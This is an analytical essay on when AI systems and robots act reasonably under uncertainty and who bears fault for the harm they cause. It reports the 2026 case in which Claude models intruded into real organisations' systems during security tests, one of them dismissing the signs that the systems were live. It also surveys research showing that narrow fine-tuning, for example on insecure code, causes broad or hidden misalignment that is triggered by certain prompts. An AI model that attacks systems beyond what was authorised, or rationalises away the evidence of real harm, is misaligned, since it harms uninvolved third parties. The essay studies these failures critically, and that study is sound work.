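Consider a software agent that runs security tests. It has found a target that is probably a test system but might be a live one belonging to somebody else. Attacking a test system brings a benefit of 10, and attacking a live one does harm of 1,000. The agent can first make a reliable check that costs 1, and it will attack only if the check shows a test system. Let *p* be the chance, on the agent's evidence, that the target is live. The expected values are then:

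- acting at once: 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p*
- checking first: 10(1 − *p*) − 1 = 9 − 10*p*

| Chance that the target is live | Act at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.495 | 8.995 |
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 8.99 |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | 8.95 |
| 2% | −10.2 | 8.8 |
| 50% | −495 | 4 |

Checking is better whenever the chance of a live target exceeds 0.1%, which is the loss from checking (1) divided by the harm it prevents (1,000). The benefit of 10 doesn't affect this threshold, because the agent gets it from a test system whether or not it checks.

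At 2%, the agent has good grounds for believing that it faces a test system, and it would be right 98 times out of 100. But attacking at once is still unreasonable, because its expected value is −10.2, compared with 8.8 if the agent checks first. Attacking without checking is reckless even if the agent is lucky and the target turns out to be a test system.

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion at 2% doesn't depend on the exact values. If the harm were 100, the threshold would rise to 1% and checking would still be better. If the check missed one live target in ten, the value of checking first would fall from 8.8 to 6.8, still far above −10.2. If it missed half of them, the value would fall to −1.2, and the agent would do best to leave the target alone, which is worth 0.

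Leaving the target alone is also an option when there is no time to check, and it is better than attacking at once whenever the chance of a live target is above about 1%. So even if a tight deadline excuses a system for not checking, it may not excuse the attack.

The same calculation can be used to test the objection that 20 crossings are too few to rely on when people are nearby. Treating the expectation from the NARS formula with *k* = 1 as a probability gives about a 2.4% chance, based on the robot's record, that the next panel would fail. If a safe crossing is worth 10, an injury −1,000 and taking a reliable photograph −1, crossing at once was worth about −14 and photographing the panel first about 8.8. On those figures, the careful robot should have photographed the panel first if it had a camera and enough time. It would have needed about 500 safe crossings before the photograph stopped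 being worth taking. A robot with no camera should have gone another way, if it could, or waited for someone to inspect the panel.

A system might also be unable to tell when it should check. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved its performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after making mistakes. The coin had moved but was still on the screen, so in one sense the agent had the evidence, yet its internal state seemed not to represent the coin at all. A developer who wants a system to check in time may have to base the check on the possible harm, whether or not the system shows any sign of doubt.

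### The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information.

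Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. It set no limits on where they could look for the hidden information. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, the models did have internet access. Three models reached real systems and responded differently to the signs that those systems were live.

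| Model | Signs of a live system | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not reach the fictional company but found a real one with the same name. In every run it eventually recognised the system as real. | It continued the attack in all four runs. |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It had to obtain accounts from outside services before it could publish harmful code. Outside computers then began running the code. | It considered that it might be on the real internet, decided that it was in a simulation and went on. |
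| An internal research model (one run) | It found that a system it had already entered belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise. | It concluded that the system was real and stopped. |

Anthropic writes that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated. This is fair for the opening stages. The company running the test had told them it was a simulation, and such tests often include realistic details, so a convincing target would not have been strong evidence that the target was real. The models were also told to attack as part of the exercise.

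The rarity of the problem supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found intrusions in six of them, or about one in 23,500. A model that started with that chance of meeting a live system would have been well below the 0.1% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the example above. But a sign about 24 times as likely to come from a live system as from a simulated one would have raised the probability above that threshold. This is only a rough guide, because nobody had the figure at the time and the six cases exclude runs in which a model could reach the internet but no intrusion followed.

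Opus 4.7 fails on even the most lenient view of which evidence counts, because it recognized in its written reasoning that the target was real. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic gives this assumption as the general reason the model continued, but reports the reasoning for only those two runs. The assumption was also a poor one, because the model had learned by reaching a real company that the prompt was wrong about internet access. It then had less reason to trust the prompt on anything else, including whether the target was legitimate.

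Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the code on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry for two reasons. It did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, which were in fact genuine, and the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. But a model learns mostly from text written before its release, so it should expect unfamiliar names and later dates on the real internet too. An observation that is about equally likely in a real and a simulated environment should barely change a system's estimate of which one it is in.

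Mythos 5 treated those observations as conclusive and never reconsidered. When outside computers began running its code, it took them for scripted parts of the test. It had already identified how serious a mistake would be, so even a small remaining doubt should have been enough to make it check or stop. Anthropic takes a similar view, saying that, whatever the model believed, the lengths to which it went "fall short of ideal behavior".

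Sealed exercises may also leave a model's goal ambiguous, as the coin at the end of the level did. If every machine the model can reach belongs to the test, "attack whatever leads to the hidden information" and "attack only what the testers set up" lead to the same targets, so success cannot show which rule the model has learned. Anthropic reports no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and its account does not establish that their training caused the behaviour. But a tester who wants to rely on a model following the second rule has to include machines that the model can reach but isn't allowed to attack.

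The research model recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting, which is what Anthropic most wanted to see. Anthropic suggests that newer models may be responding better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The account is Anthropic's own, and an independent review by the evaluation organisation METR was still under discussion when it was published. The open connection was a failure by the people who set up the tests, but their share of the blame is a separate question from whether the models acted reasonably.

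Even the research model stopped later than it should have. It probably found the details of the account only after it had broken in, too late to use them in deciding whether to do so. But before it entered anyone's system, it had failed to reach its assigned target, looked for others online, and scanned roughly 9,000 of them, although Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. That contradiction was reason enough to find out whose systems these were.

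## Does acting reasonably remove fault?

Even when an inspector finds that a system used its evidence well and looked for more when it should have, the system may still have caused harm. It is tempting to conclude that the system was not at fault. Wang's theory concerns intelligence and makes no claim about fault, but it provides the starting point for an argument to that effect:

1. Under AIKR, no system can guarantee a good outcome.
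2. Nothing is at fault for missing a standard it could not meet.
3. The standard a system can meet is to make good use of its experience and resources.
4. This system met that standard.

Therefore, the harm shows no fault in the system.

The robot with 20 safe crossings is a poor test of this argument, because on the figures used earlier it should have photographed the panel. Suppose instead that it has made 2,000 safe crossings. The NARS formula with *k* = 1 then gives about a 0.025% chance of collapse, well below the 0.1% at which a photograph becomes worth taking. The robot crosses, the panel gives way and the load injures a worker. Premise 4 is true of this robot, so the argument depends on the other three.

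### What the system could have done

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang debated whether researchers should work out how to make advanced AI safe before they build it. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, thought they should. Wang replied that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that has to work with insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). Even if people agreed on its goals and found a way to enforce them, it could do damage out of ignorance in a new situation. He accepted that keeping a system's goals, knowledge and resources constant might guarantee safety, but said the result would be an ordinary, unintelligent computer.

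Premise 1 is hard to deny for a system that takes on open-ended tasks, but it establishes less than the argument needs. A system that cannot guarantee a good outcome may still be able to produce one. The robot had no reason to take another aisle that day, but it could have, and nobody would have been hurt. For premise 2 to cover this case, "could not meet" has to mean "could not be sure of meeting".

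Read that way, premise 2 conflicts with how promises work. *Finding Excuses for J=K* (Heil, 2022) discusses the philosopher Jessica Brown's example of Anna, who has promised to collect her grandmother from the airport. Anna drives the route regularly and has never needed more than an hour. She is confident an hour and a half will be enough, but a motorway pile-up brings the whole town to a standstill. Her promise was binding and she broke it, even though she could never have been sure of keeping it.

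If fault means failing to meet a standard that applied, Anna was at fault, although few people would blame her. Premise 2 is far more plausible as a claim about blame. Whether it also holds for right and wrong depends on whether a standard about results can apply to someone who cannot foresee them, which philosophers dispute.

### Jackson's drug case

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published an example in support of the evidence standard. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) recounts it as follows. A doctor named Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

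Suppose that a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000, and treat the relief from drug A as certain.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Jackson concludes that Jill ought to prescribe drug A, which is the sensible choice even though she knows it is not the best drug. The outcome standard, in the form that philosophers debate, requires whichever action would in fact have the best result. That is prescribing either drug B or drug C, and Jill has no way to find out which. Choosing the drug most likely to be the best doesn't help her either, because B and C each have a 50% chance, so she would have to pick one at random and risk John's life.

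A robot would face the same problem if it had a long route that was certainly safe and two short ones, one of which crossed a weak panel, but had no evidence of which one. It should take the long route, even though one of the short routes would be better.

Objectivists hold that the facts determine what is right, whatever anyone knew, and that a person's evidence affects only whether they deserve blame. The philosopher Peter Graham has defended this view since at least 2010. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, he imagines that Chen is about to turn on a light to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch will do nothing else, but flipping it will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. According to the objectivist, flipping the switch is wrong, but Chen is blameless. Similarly, someone who leaves a cloakroom with another person's jacket because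 it looks identical to their own wrongs the owner but is not to blame. Chen would even deserve blame for leaving the light off, since as far as she knew she could help Gomez without harming anyone.

Graham also denies that objectivism leaves people like Jill without guidance. He compares her to someone who cares only about her own well-being and comes to believe that it consists of pleasure. That person can work out how pleasant each possible result would be and use a reasonable decision theory to choose an option. Jill can do the same with the values in the table, and she will choose drug A. Critics may object that the guidance then comes from the decision theory rather than from objectivism. Graham answers that applying any moral theory requires some kind of reasoning, if only logical deduction.

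His reply succeeds, but it relies on Jill's evidence, because she needs it to calculate the expected values. A designer would therefore give a robot much the same decision rule whichever side is right. After the accident, a defender of the evidence standard would say that the robot with 2,000 safe crossings did nothing wrong, while an objectivist would say that it did something wrong but was not to blame. So objectivists can accept the argument's conclusion about this robot if fault means blame, but they reject premise 2 if fault means wrongdoing.

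Mason favours the evidence standard but does not think it always guides people. In an example she discusses from the philosopher Holly Smith, a doctor, Harry, must choose between three treatments. Each might work, but at worst the first would cost the patient the use of a foot, the second the left hand and the third, worst of all, the right hand. Harry doesn't know the probabilities. A colleague tells him that the treatment that risks the foot is not the best choice on the evidence. Harry might sensibly choose it anyway to limit the damage, just as Jill chose a drug she knew was not the best. Mason points out that the example fails if the standard depends on Harry's own beliefs, since his colleague knows probabilities he does not. Premise 3 is therefore safest when the standard counts only evidence the system has or could reasonably get.

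### Four verdicts

The argument concludes that there is no fault "in the system", which is ambiguous. A driver can be at fault for a crash, and there can also be a fault in her brakes. The conclusion could therefore clear the system of any of several charges:

- An action is **rational** if the system made good use of its evidence and resources in pursuing its goals.
- It is **permissible** if it broke no rule of conduct that applied.
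- The system is **blameless** if nobody could fairly resent or condemn it for the action.
- The system is **free of defect** if it provided the safety that people were entitled to expect.

Premises 3 and 4 support only the conclusion that the action was rational. A robot that has learned from a good record to ignore the five-metre limit around people may be acting rationally, but crossing that limit is still impermissible. A floor panel is blameless because nobody can sensibly resent it, but it isn't rational and may well be defective. A robot could reason perfectly with its sensors and still be defective because it lacks a floor scanner that people were entitled to expect.

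### A robot with a harmful goal

Wang would agree that rational behaviour can be impermissible. In his exchange with Muehlhauser, he calls intelligence "morally neutral" because designers can give a system any initial goals, and because systems with the same design and initial goals can develop very different goals from different experiences.

Suppose someone gives a robot the goal of ruining a rival firm's inventory. Over several weeks, it learns which shelves tip over easily and when the guards take their breaks. It then brings a shelf down on a pallet of glassware. The robot used its experience and time very well, so it satisfies premises 3 and 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that the damage shows no fault.

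The argument was meant to cover harm caused by a lack of knowledge or time, but the saboteur had enough of both. It correctly predicted the result and intended it. One could restrict the argument to harms the system did not intend, but it would still fail for a robot whose goal leaves out something important.

Suppose the robot with 20 safe crossings and a 2.4% chance of a collapse has a goal that counts deliveries but not injuries. By its own calculation, crossing at once is worth about 9.76 and photographing the panel first about 8.76, so it crosses. When an injury counted as −1,000, crossing at once was worth about −14. The two calculations use the same evidence and differ only in the value placed on an injury.

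Mason separates an agent's beliefs, probability estimates and values. A judge can assess each using what the agent actually has or what it would be reasonable to have, and Mason prefers the reasonable version for all three. Relative rationality, by contrast, tests how well a system uses its knowledge but doesn't assess its goals, so anyone who uses it to judge accidents has to add a requirement about how much weight the system gives to people's safety.

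It may be hard to say where a harmful goal came from. Muehlhauser expected advanced systems to protect their final goals from change, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. If he is right, a harmful final goal will tend to persist. Wang expected goals to keep changing with experience. If so, a system might acquire a harmful goal by adapting properly to a bad training history.

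### A robot with false experience

In another warehouse, the robot's goals are fine but its experience is false. A trainer who wants to cause an accident loads a log of 2,000 made-up safe crossings. The log looks genuine, and the robot cannot check it. The robot drives onto its first real panel, which gives way and injures a worker. The robot's record is identical to that of the robot with 2,000 real crossings, so the two are equally rational by Wang's standard.

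The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes a similar case about belief, in which a powerful demon deceives a person by giving him experiences and memories indistinguishable from our own. His beliefs about the world are mostly false, but he seems to reason as well as anyone else. This is a problem for the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process has produced it.

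The philosopher Timothy Williamson answers that such a person has an excuse for his beliefs but no justification. As Heil explains, Williamson starts with a primary norm, such as keeping promises, and derives two others from it: to be the sort of person who keeps promises, and to do what that sort of person would do in the situation. Someone who keeps a promise is justified, while someone who breaks it but does what a promise-keeper would have done has an excuse. Williamson writes, "With a good enough excuse, one is blameless but not justified."

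Williamson's primary norm for belief is knowledge, and "J=K" in Heil's title stands for the view that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. Heil imagines a museum that has replaced a piece of Victorian jewellery with a perfect copy because it expects a robbery. Mary sees the copy and believes that it is Victorian. Mark visits a few days later, when the original is back, and believes the same. They reason in the same way, but on the J=K view Mark's belief is justified, while Mary only has an excuse for hers.

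Williamson's distinction separates the two robots if the primary norm is to avoid damaging property or injuring people. The robot with the forged log broke this norm, but it has an excuse for crossing and for its false belief that the panel would hold, because a robot disposed to follow the norm would have crossed given the same record. The saboteur's beliefs about the shelves were true and well supported, so they probably count as knowledge and are justified. Its action was neither justified nor excused, because a robot disposed to avoid damage would have left the shelf alone.

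Someone might defend the saboteur by supposing that its training had made sabotage seem right to it. This defence appeals to internalism about justification, which Williamson defines in *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi* as the view that what is inside the mind determines justification. Williamson tests that kind of view with a consistent neo-Nazi to whom it seems that he ought to kill innocent people. If how things seem were enough for justification, the neo-Nazi's belief would be justified. A theory that counts him as justified for this reason would also count as justified any system whose trainers had given it bad enough values.

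| Robot | Rational by its own goals | Permissible | Blameless, if blame applies | Free of defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real crossings | Yes | Yes by the evidence standard, no for an objectivist | Yes | Depends on the safety people could expect |
| 2,000 forged crossings | Yes | Yes by the evidence standard, no for an objectivist | Yes | Doubtful if it should have been able to detect forgeries |
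| Counts only deliveries | Yes | No | No | No |
| Saboteur | Yes | No | No | No |

*Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* argues that an excuse can be to someone's credit, because it can rest on a display of real cognitive ability. This answers the complaint that an excuse is too little for an agent like the robot with the forged log, which made no mistake it could have detected. The label "excuse" still has practical consequences, since a person who took the wrong jacket has an excellent excuse but still has to give it back.

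Williamson's account can also be too generous. In Brown's example, Bertrand makes the same promise as Anna but hardly ever drives to the airport. While flirting with a colleague at the office party, he persuades himself by wishful thinking that half an hour will be enough. If he is normally careful about what he believes, Williamson's account seems to excuse him, because a normally careful person would do the same on a bad day. Heil responds by requiring a specific way of coming to know, such as generalising from many cases, as Anna did. Wishful thinking does not qualify. Similarly, a developer cannot excuse a system's reckless decision by showing that the system usually decides well.

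### Does the standard excuse every error?

Under the evidence standard, a system's behaviour is judged by the history the system actually had. The standard therefore does not excuse everything, even though any behaviour is a sensible response to some possible history. The robot with 20 crossings is judged on those 20, even if its behaviour would have been reasonable with the other robot's record of 2,000.

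A defender might keep the record as it is and change the learning rule. If *k* were 0.04 instead of 1, the NARS formula would put the chance of a collapse after 20 safe crossings just below 0.1%, and the robot could skip the photograph. But after only one crossing, a robot with that rule would have been about 98% sure that the next would have the same result, whether the first was safe or failed. An inspector can check whether the robot behaves this way in other situations, and even if it does, she can reject the rule as far too hasty.

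Premise 2 is the bigger problem here. If the robot's designer set *k* at 0.04, the robot could not have reasoned better, so premise 2 implies that its poor reasoning was not a fault. The same defence would work for every system, since each does what its design and experience lead it to do.

To avoid this, "could" in premise 2 must refer to what a competent system could have done with the same evidence, time and computing power. Philosophers who want morality to guide action face a similar choice. Graham mentions a person who invariably makes logical mistakes when applying general principles and arguably cannot use any moral theory. To exclude him, they must set the standard by a somewhat idealised agent. Mason's reasonable agent is one example, "good enough at making probability estimates" but without exceptional powers. By this standard, poor inference and failure to inquire are still faults,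 even in a system built to make those mistakes.

This solution can condemn someone for what he could not help, which seems unfair. Mason admits that her standard gives no practical guidance to an agent who is less than reasonable. The evidence standard still excuses some errors, probably including the CoinRun agent's failure to go for the coin.

### Systems that are not moral agents

The worry about unfairness has less force if the system is not the kind of thing that can be treated unfairly. The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two kinds of circumstance in which people normally withhold resentment. Holton summarises them in *Free Will XI*. In the first, someone was pushed, acted under duress or did not realise that they would cause harm. In the second, the person is "scarcely an agent", such as a child or someone with a mental illness.

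Saying that a forged log deceived the robot pleads ignorance on its behalf, as Chen could plead ignorance about the bomb. The plea matters only if resentment would have been appropriate had the robot known the log was forged. Graham suggests that morality arguably applies only to beings with the concepts of right and wrong, which would explain why very small children and most animals cannot act wrongly. On that view, an ordinary warehouse robot is blameless whether it acts carefully or drives onto a visibly sagging panel, so it needs no defense based on its evidence.

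Language models are harder to classify. Claude Mythos 5's remark that a real attack would be "NOT okay" may show that the model has a concept of wrongdoing, or only that it has learned how people use the phrase.

Some standards can apply to agents that lack moral concepts. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* considers a small child who mistakes a realistic fake apple for a real one. The child may be unable to think about whether she knows that it is an apple, but she can still do what someone disposed to gain knowledge would do, and so have an excuse. A robot can likewise meet or miss a standard of good inference without understanding it. Fault in this limited sense applies to any adaptive system that people hold to a standard of conduct, and engineers can use it to work out what to change. Blame requires something more, which a warehouse robot almost certainly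 lacks.

### Why a faultless system may need repair

Someone reviewing a past decision to see what to change can use information that came too late for the decision. In Mason's discussion, Jill might later discover that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure. She could then say that prescribing drug B would have been right. The discovery does not make her original choice unreasonable, but it will help her choose better for the next patient.

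The robot with the forged log shows why it can be a mistake to leave the correction to the system. After the collapse, its record contains 2,000 false entries for safe crossings and one real failure. The NARS formula puts the chance that the next panel will fail at about 0.075%, still below the 0.1% threshold, so the robot would reasonably cross again without taking a photograph. Once a technician deletes the false entries, only the collapse remains, and the estimated chance rises to 75%. The robot's reasoning was sound, but it would have kept driving onto these panels until somebody corrected its memory.

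The robot with 2,000 real crossings has no false entries to delete, but it may need a change too. If an investigation shows that the latest shipment of panels is weaker, the warehouse firm should give that information to every robot in the building, including those that have never had an accident.

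## How blame moves to training history and operators

The robot with the forged log reasoned well from a false record, and the obvious person to blame for the injury is the trainer who forged it. Most bad records have no such culprit. A developer may have picked the data carelessly, an operator may never have looked at it, or everyone may have been careful and still not known what the system would learn from it. To assign blame, an investigator has to find out how much of the behaviour came from the system's experience and who controlled that experience.

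### Education and design

Pei Wang thinks an AI's experience matters most. In a 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he predicted that a friendly AI would be mainly the result of "proper education, not proper design". He said that asking designers for a safe AI was like requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals.

His reason is that an adaptive system's goals change with experience, because the system uses its beliefs to derive new goals from its original ones. Suppose the warehouse robot starts with only the goal of delivering stock quickly. It learns that people in the aisles slow it down, and that they jump aside when it drives at them. It may then adopt the goal of driving at people. The original goal does not logically imply this one, and the same robot in an empty warehouse would never have acquired it. Wang concludes that a designer cannot fully control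 a system's goals without also controlling all its experience, which he considers practically impossible. He still expects controlling experience, especially early on, to be the main way to make such systems safer.

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue in *Safe Baby AGI* that a newly built general AI would know very little, so its developers could choose what it learned, watch for harmful skills, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. They call this influence an "opportunity and responsibility". On their account, the people who train a system have duties from the first day. The paper sets aside deliberate misuse by humans, so it doesn't address forged logs.

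Muehlhauser replied that he could not tell whether he and Wang disagreed about education. In the approach to friendly AI that he found most promising, the system would also learn what people value, and then work out what they would value if they knew more. But he expected experience to change only an advanced system's instrumental goals, which are means to something else, and not its final ones. In his view, driving at people would be an instrumental goal, and the original mistake was giving the robot a final goal that left people out.

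Both explanations can be true of the same robot, since either a better final goal or a different warehouse would have prevented the behaviour. The robot's education also depends on its learning method. Whoever designs that method decides what the robot can learn from and how quickly it drops a precaution, so a poor education doesn't automatically clear the designer of blame.

In comments on the dialogue, readers raised several limits to the comparison with parents. One wrote that humans are terrible at educating children, and that an AI would lack the drives and physical limits that make most people predictable. Another answered that children, on average, grow up to be average people. A third pointed out that developers can control an AI's upbringing to a degree no parent could imagine.

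Developers have fewer excuses than parents because they can choose how their software learns, train many copies under different conditions, and keep the one that turns out best. Parents can't do any of this with a child. Children also grow up and become responsible for what they do, which is partly why people stop blaming the parents. An ordinary warehouse robot never becomes responsible for what it does, so if anyone is to blame for what it learned, it has to be a person.

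### Changing the experience and keeping the method

Because developers can copy a system, they can test whether its experience caused a harm. They keep the learning method and starting model fixed, change the experience, and see whether the harmful behaviour disappears. In the forged-log case, an identical robot with an empty record would put the chance of a collapse at 50% by the NARS formula, so it would photograph the panel before crossing. The forged entries therefore caused the original robot to cross without taking a photograph.

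Developers can also do the reverse test, keeping the experience and changing the method. The simulated mice that ignored the cheese learned to look for it when researchers used a different rule to train them on the same supply of mazes. If either change would remove the harm, both the experience and the method contributed to it.

Experiments show how much training can change a language model's behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The requests did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing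 to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour of many kinds.

Betley's team also trained two sets of comparison models. One set learned from the same requests with secure code as the answers. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the requests asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither set became broadly misaligned on the original tests. The second result is especially informative because only the requests had changed. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching requests explain the flaws, so the answers don't imply that the assistant means harm.

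A single line of text can have a similar effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result, and removed the sentence before testing. The model still wrote insecure code, but it showed far less misalignment elsewhere. A line saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked, but a very similar line that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues think such a line makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

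Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the comparison on a wider range of subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and asked them 44 unrelated questions. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not cause it. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money.

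The starting model and the questions were the same, so the answers must have made the difference. Earlier training also mattered. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona", which is strongest in ordinary text when morally questionable characters are speaking. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The bad advice had apparently brought out a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

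In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found further signs that the starting model matters. They scored the harmlessness of answers to individual questions before and after fine-tuning. On their two larger sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' scores correlated significantly with the pretrained model's in nine of 12 comparisons, although the average correlation was only about 0.3. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. A data supplier who knew nothing about the starting model would have lacked part of the explanation.

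The same researchers fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site. The lowest-voted answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-voted ones caused it to a lesser degree. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI result for correct answers, but GPT-4o had written those answers itself. Training on human writing, even good writing, may disturb habits that a model acquired in earlier safety training. The OpenAI team likewise saw mild misalignment and some incoherence after fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmless human-written text.

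It can also be hard to tell whether the harm has disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching data, and the resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the question mentioned class materials and a legitimate purpose, as the training requests had, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions, so the wording alone was not responsible. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

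Mixing good data with bad can hide the problem in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When it was asked to put its answers in a code template, 25% were misaligned. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions would have concluded that a little good data had fixed the model.

### Who could control and foresee what

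These experiments identify causes, and a harm usually has several. In the insecure-code case, training on better answers, adding one line to the requests, or perhaps starting from a different model would have reduced the harm. A different person may be responsible for each of these choices, and causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy.

One of Tan and colleagues' datasets shows why. It consists of questions about art, music and literature with eccentric answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models fine-tuned on it became misaligned to some extent, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Suppose a company had sold this dataset to a developer in 2023. The data would have been a cause of the resulting model's misalignment, but it is hard to see what the company should have done differently, because nobody could have been expected to guess that training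 a model on eccentric tastes would make it misaligned.

Investigators can therefore apply the evidence standard to people too, and ask what each person who shaped the training history could control and foresee.

| Who | What they could control | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The starting model, the learning method, the choice of data, and testing before release | Known ways for training to go wrong, and whatever reasonable tests would reveal |
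| Data supplier | The accuracy and labelling of the data | Harm from errors in the data, but rarely its wider effects on a model it has never seen |
| Operator | The tasks, the place of use, supervision, and any retraining on its own records | Local dangers, and patterns in near misses |
| User | Their own requests and feedback | The likely result of a request, but seldom how feedback will change later behaviour |
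| Attacker | The false data or instructions they plant | The harm they intend, and sometimes more |

An oversight that was excusable in one year can be careless a few years later, because developers have more evidence about the risk. Before the 2025 experiments, a developer who fine-tuned a model on sloppy code could reasonably expect sloppy code in return. A developer who does so now has published evidence that the damage may spread, and that it may appear only when prompts resemble the training data. In the OpenAI experiments, health data caused misalignment when a quarter of the answers were wrong, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training.

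A person who causes a surprising harm is not always excused. A supplier that sells code as secure without checking it is at fault for the security holes, even though it could not have foreseen that a model trained on the code would praise Nazis. It is harder to decide whether the supplier is also responsible for the praise, but most people would probably hold it less responsible than a developer who had the finished model and could have tested it.

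Attackers are the easiest to blame, but others may share the blame. The OpenAI researchers warn that someone could use innocuous-looking data to poison a model through a developer's own fine-tuning service. A robot maker that lets any technician load a log without checking its source likewise makes forgery easy. Sometimes the operator supplies the false information. In the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the people running the tests wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

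### Matthias's responsibility gap

In some cases, every row of the table may come up empty. A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a learning system for which, it is claimed, no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the classic case for such gaps in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
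2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it is in use, in response to its surroundings.
3. For a growing class of such machines' actions, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what the machine does.
4. Therefore, nobody can justly be held responsible for those actions.

He adds that society is unlikely to give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Moral practice and the law would then have to deal with the gap in some other way.

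Matthias's main example, which resembles the warehouse robot, is a vehicle on Mars that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, along with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these memories to choose its route. It falls into a hole, though the operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered after landing. Matthias also imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. Makers of systems that learn by trial and error have to allow some errors, because the systems cannot learn without making them.

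Premise 1 is plausible if "control" includes control over risks. A driver who sets off with bad brakes cannot control the car when a child steps out, but she could have had the brakes checked. The lift manufacturer may not be able to predict a particular delay, but it can decide how long the lift may leave anyone waiting before a simple fixed rule takes over. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He regards this as a separate point, but if people complain after an accident that someone released a risky machine without a warning or a safeguard, that responsibility is often all they were looking for.

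He also rejects statistics as an answer because, he says, even if 97% of lifts perform close to their best, that doesn't guarantee against an error. This is true, but few careful people can offer a guarantee. Surgeons know the death rate of an operation without knowing which patients will die, and they can still be at fault for operating when the odds are bad. To be responsible for a risk, a developer only needs to know roughly how large it is.

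Premise 3 has become weaker in one respect. Matthias wrote that people cannot look at the information stored inside a neural network and can only infer it from the network's behaviour. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona pattern became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model's answers still showed no misalignment. A developer who monitored such patterns could detect a problem before any test question revealed it. But the researchers already knew what kind of problem to look for, and a developer might miss an unfamiliar one.

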